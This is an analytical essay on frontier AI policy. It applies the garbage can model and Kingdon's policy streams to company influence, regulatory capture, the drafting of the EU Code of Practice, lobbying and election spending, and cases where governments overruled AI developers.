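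The opposite arrangement, in which each problem belongs to one choice and participants may go anywhere, works much better and leads to quick decisions. The simulated large, rich university had this structure in good times, when most of its choices solved problems. So the model doesn't treat a stable set of participants as a fault in itself. It matters more whether people with effort to spare can reach the choice where the problems are.

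Some of AI policy looks like the worse arrangement. Officials have narrow jobs, while people can attach almost any worry about AI to almost any summit or bill. British testers can find a dangerous ability in a model but can't stop its release. A minister responsible for economic growth can host a summit where delegates raise weapons, jobs, bias and the environment, and the minister can then leave all of these issues to the next host.

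The match is poor in other ways. In the model, an organization with this structure makes nearly all its decisions, but Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, and the British government has not introduced the law it promised. Companies have also fixed flaws that testers reported, whereas the simulated organization did not solve its problems.

The companies can attend almost everything, so they are closer to the most important participant in the paper's hierarchical decision structure than to a specialized participant. In that hierarchy, the most important participant may work on all ten choices and the least important may work on only one. A developer with a large policy staff can follow a California bill, a Brussels consultation and a summit in the same month, while an official it deals with may be responsible for only one of them.

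### Who owns the solutions

The larger difference is that nobody in the simulation owns anything. No participant can hide a problem, withhold a solution or make others ask permission to use it. The solution coefficient is the same for everyone, so two participants with the same energy and access to choices are interchangeable.

Unlike a technology minister, a frontier developer owns the model that the government wants to test, decides what outsiders may see before release, and usually learns of a flaw first. Government effort can't fully make up for these advantages. During the September 2026 hold on British access, the institute had the same researchers and computers as before, but they were of little use for testing a new model it did not have.

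The program could represent part of this by letting one participant reduce the solution coefficient for everyone else. If withholding information cut it from 0.6 to 0.3, the organization's effective energy over a whole run would fall from 66 units to 33. That would still cover the 22 units that the problems need under a light load. Under a moderate load they need 44, so people working as hard as before would have enough energy for at most three-quarters of them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a kind of power that the 1972 model leaves out.

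*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar point about real regulators. It argues that lawmakers who recognize their own ignorance look for people with expertise, and that the large technology companies supplying it have their own interests. It considers regulatory capture more likely in industries where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

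### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

The best direct evidence on company influence comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of these experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

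Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a policy that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which affects what policymakers pay attention to. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and managing the information that officials receive in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did status, which leads officials to defer to people they admire.

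If the experts are right about agenda-setting, the companies affect the stream of problems. A company that helps decide which dangers officials worry about has influenced the outcome before anyone proposes a measure.

The interviews have limits. The researchers showed the experts a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so the answers partly reflect what was in the table. The counts record how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often it changed a law. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before most of the laws and disputes of the past two years.

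Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it already had. Most also worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. One expert gave an example from the EU AI Act, where companies had tried to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The older theory of capture, and much of the public argument about AI, concerns the opposite danger, that large companies will ask for strict rules to keep out small ones.

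The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement resembles the garbage can model's first condition, vague or conflicting preferences. It also makes capture hard to diagnose, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether a policy serves it.

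### Companies in every stream

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, apply Kingdon's theory to the large technology companies. They add a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three and put the companies at its center. They argue that these companies use their control of technology and their political influence within and across all the streams, mainly in their own interest. They also argue that the arrival of ChatGPT drew attention to AI and concentrated still more power in the companies.

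In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), the same three researchers call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs". Unlike Kingdon's ordinary policy entrepreneur, a super policy entrepreneur works across the streams, the stages of policymaking, and many policy areas at once. Khanal and colleagues present this as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture to compare real companies with, so a company can match it only in part.

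The idea describes the companies in the table better than fluid participation does. Anthropic published warnings about its own models, wrote the first safety framework, advised on how fast AI should advance and spent money on elections, so it has worked on problems, solutions and politics. But if one company can work in every stream, Kingdon's streams are no longer separate, and a researcher can't explain a decision by saying that separate streams happened to meet. A company's presence in a stream also doesn't show that it controlled the outcome. Taeihagh and colleagues had expected more clashes between technology companies and governments than they saw, according to a summary by the National University of Singapore. Several such clashes have since occurred in 2026.

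*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture from research literature and media reports. This catalog is useful for recognizing a tactic, but it can't show how often the tactic works, because journalists and academics have more reason to write about successful attempts at influence than about failed ones.

### The drafting of the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice is a good place to look for company influence because the companies it was meant to guide helped write it. The process began in autumn 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and governments. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the drafts, and the participants could attend plenary meetings and send comments.

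The developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, complained in 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that spring because it thought the draft neglected the public's right to reliable information.

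The Commission had a reasonable case for the workshops. The experts drafting the Code needed to know whether developers could carry out its measures. Signing was also voluntary, and the Code would have protected nobody if no developer signed it. But this reasoning gives a company more influence the more credibly it can threaten not to sign, and a press freedom group cannot make that threat.

Unequal access also doesn't show that companies changed the text. To test whether they did, a researcher could compare the drafts from before and after each workshop and check whether the changes matched what companies had asked for and other participants had opposed. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that access didn't get it everything it wanted. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it too found parts of the final text unacceptable.

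Participation was fluid mainly among people from small organizations, who joined, commented when they had time, and sometimes left. The developers had a constant reason to stay because the document concerned their products.

### Lobbying and elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Spending has grown since. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to federal disclosures. Meta spent about $26 million, though that covers every subject it lobbies on.

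Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national approach to AI instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

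These figures show how much the companies and their investors care about the rules, and that the industry funded both sides of the argument, with the side opposed to state laws much better funded. They don't show what the spending achieved, since a donor may give to a candidate who already agrees, and a well-funded candidate can still lose. Brockman's position became more complicated in November 2026, when he and Altman proposed common limits on how capable AI may become, which would be stricter than most of the state laws.

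### A lid on the can

Companies can also affect decisions without winning any argument, if everyone involved already expects a certain kind of answer. Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass studied this among American college textbook publishers in *The Lid on the Garbage Can* (1989). Editors face many of the conditions of an organized anarchy, since nobody knows for certain what makes a textbook succeed, yet the books resemble one another. Levitt and Nass argued that institutions outside the publisher, such as the academic discipline and the market, restrict what enters the can. The restriction was tighter in physics, where scholars agree on the basics, than in sociology.

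*Producing Textbook Sociology* (Manza, Sauder and Wright, 2010) describes in more detail how such a lid works. The researchers interviewed people who had written 31 of the 38 introductory sociology textbooks on the American market in the late 1990s. Nearly all such books presented the field as a contest between three schools of theory, a picture that researchers had dropped decades earlier. One author wanted to remove it. The editors asked about it in their survey of reviewers, who replied that this was how people taught the course, so it stayed. Yet nearly all the authors said that no publisher had ever dictated their content.

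Something similar may explain why governments with different worries keep choosing from the same short list of AI measures. A new official who wants to act will find that tests already exist, companies know how to take part in them, and trained people are available to run them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. They also count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Starting with a test is therefore much easier than starting with a public decision on how much risk is acceptable.

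The companies did not create this limit alone, because a government wrote Inspect and gave it away. New proposals can also get past it. Hardly any government was considering waiting periods or caps on research computing in 2023, but by December 2026 both were in a California bill. The bill's advisers included forecasters from outside the large companies. Manza and colleagues found that newcomers mattered in publishing too. Most of the newer textbooks dropped the three schools or gave them less space, while the established bestsellers kept them.

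### When companies lose

The companies often disagree about what they want from AI policy, which suggests that they haven't simply captured it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about perplexity.

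*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds two objections. The first is that technology companies, at least in recent decades, have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors, and have more often made good use of rules that already existed. The second is that a central AI regulator would also hear from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including universities, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. The first objection applies only to the older theory of capture, in which large firms seek strict rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts worry instead that companies will keep the rules weak. The second objection is stronger, since some of those groups have more voters and longer experience of lobbying than any AI company.

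Governments have also overruled the companies. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for 18 days. The EU finished its Code without Meta, and the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. California passed SB 243 over an industry coalition's opposition, though the bill was weaker than its supporters had wanted.

In these disputes, governments tended to prevail when they gave an order about a particular product or responded to a harm with known victims. The companies have kept more control over continuing technical questions, such as which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and when outsiders may look. Even SB 53 leaves the framework to the developer. This power is narrower than capture, and the companies would keep it even if they lost a legislative vote.

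### The fixed part of the process

Fluid participation therefore describes governments well but frontier developers poorly. A prime minister, a testing center's director or a bill's sponsor can leave within months, and the stated purpose of a measure may be dropped when they do. The models, the records of how they behave and most of the people who understand them stay with the companies. Someone using the garbage can model could still apply its account of timing to governments, while treating the developers as part of the structure that determines which problems and solutions can reach a choice.

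Governments can change that structure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models without relying on the companies' goodwill, and Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside the companies. Either could give officials their own knowledge of the models. How long they kept that knowledge would depend on whether the inspectors recorded their findings and whether the next minister's staff could read them.
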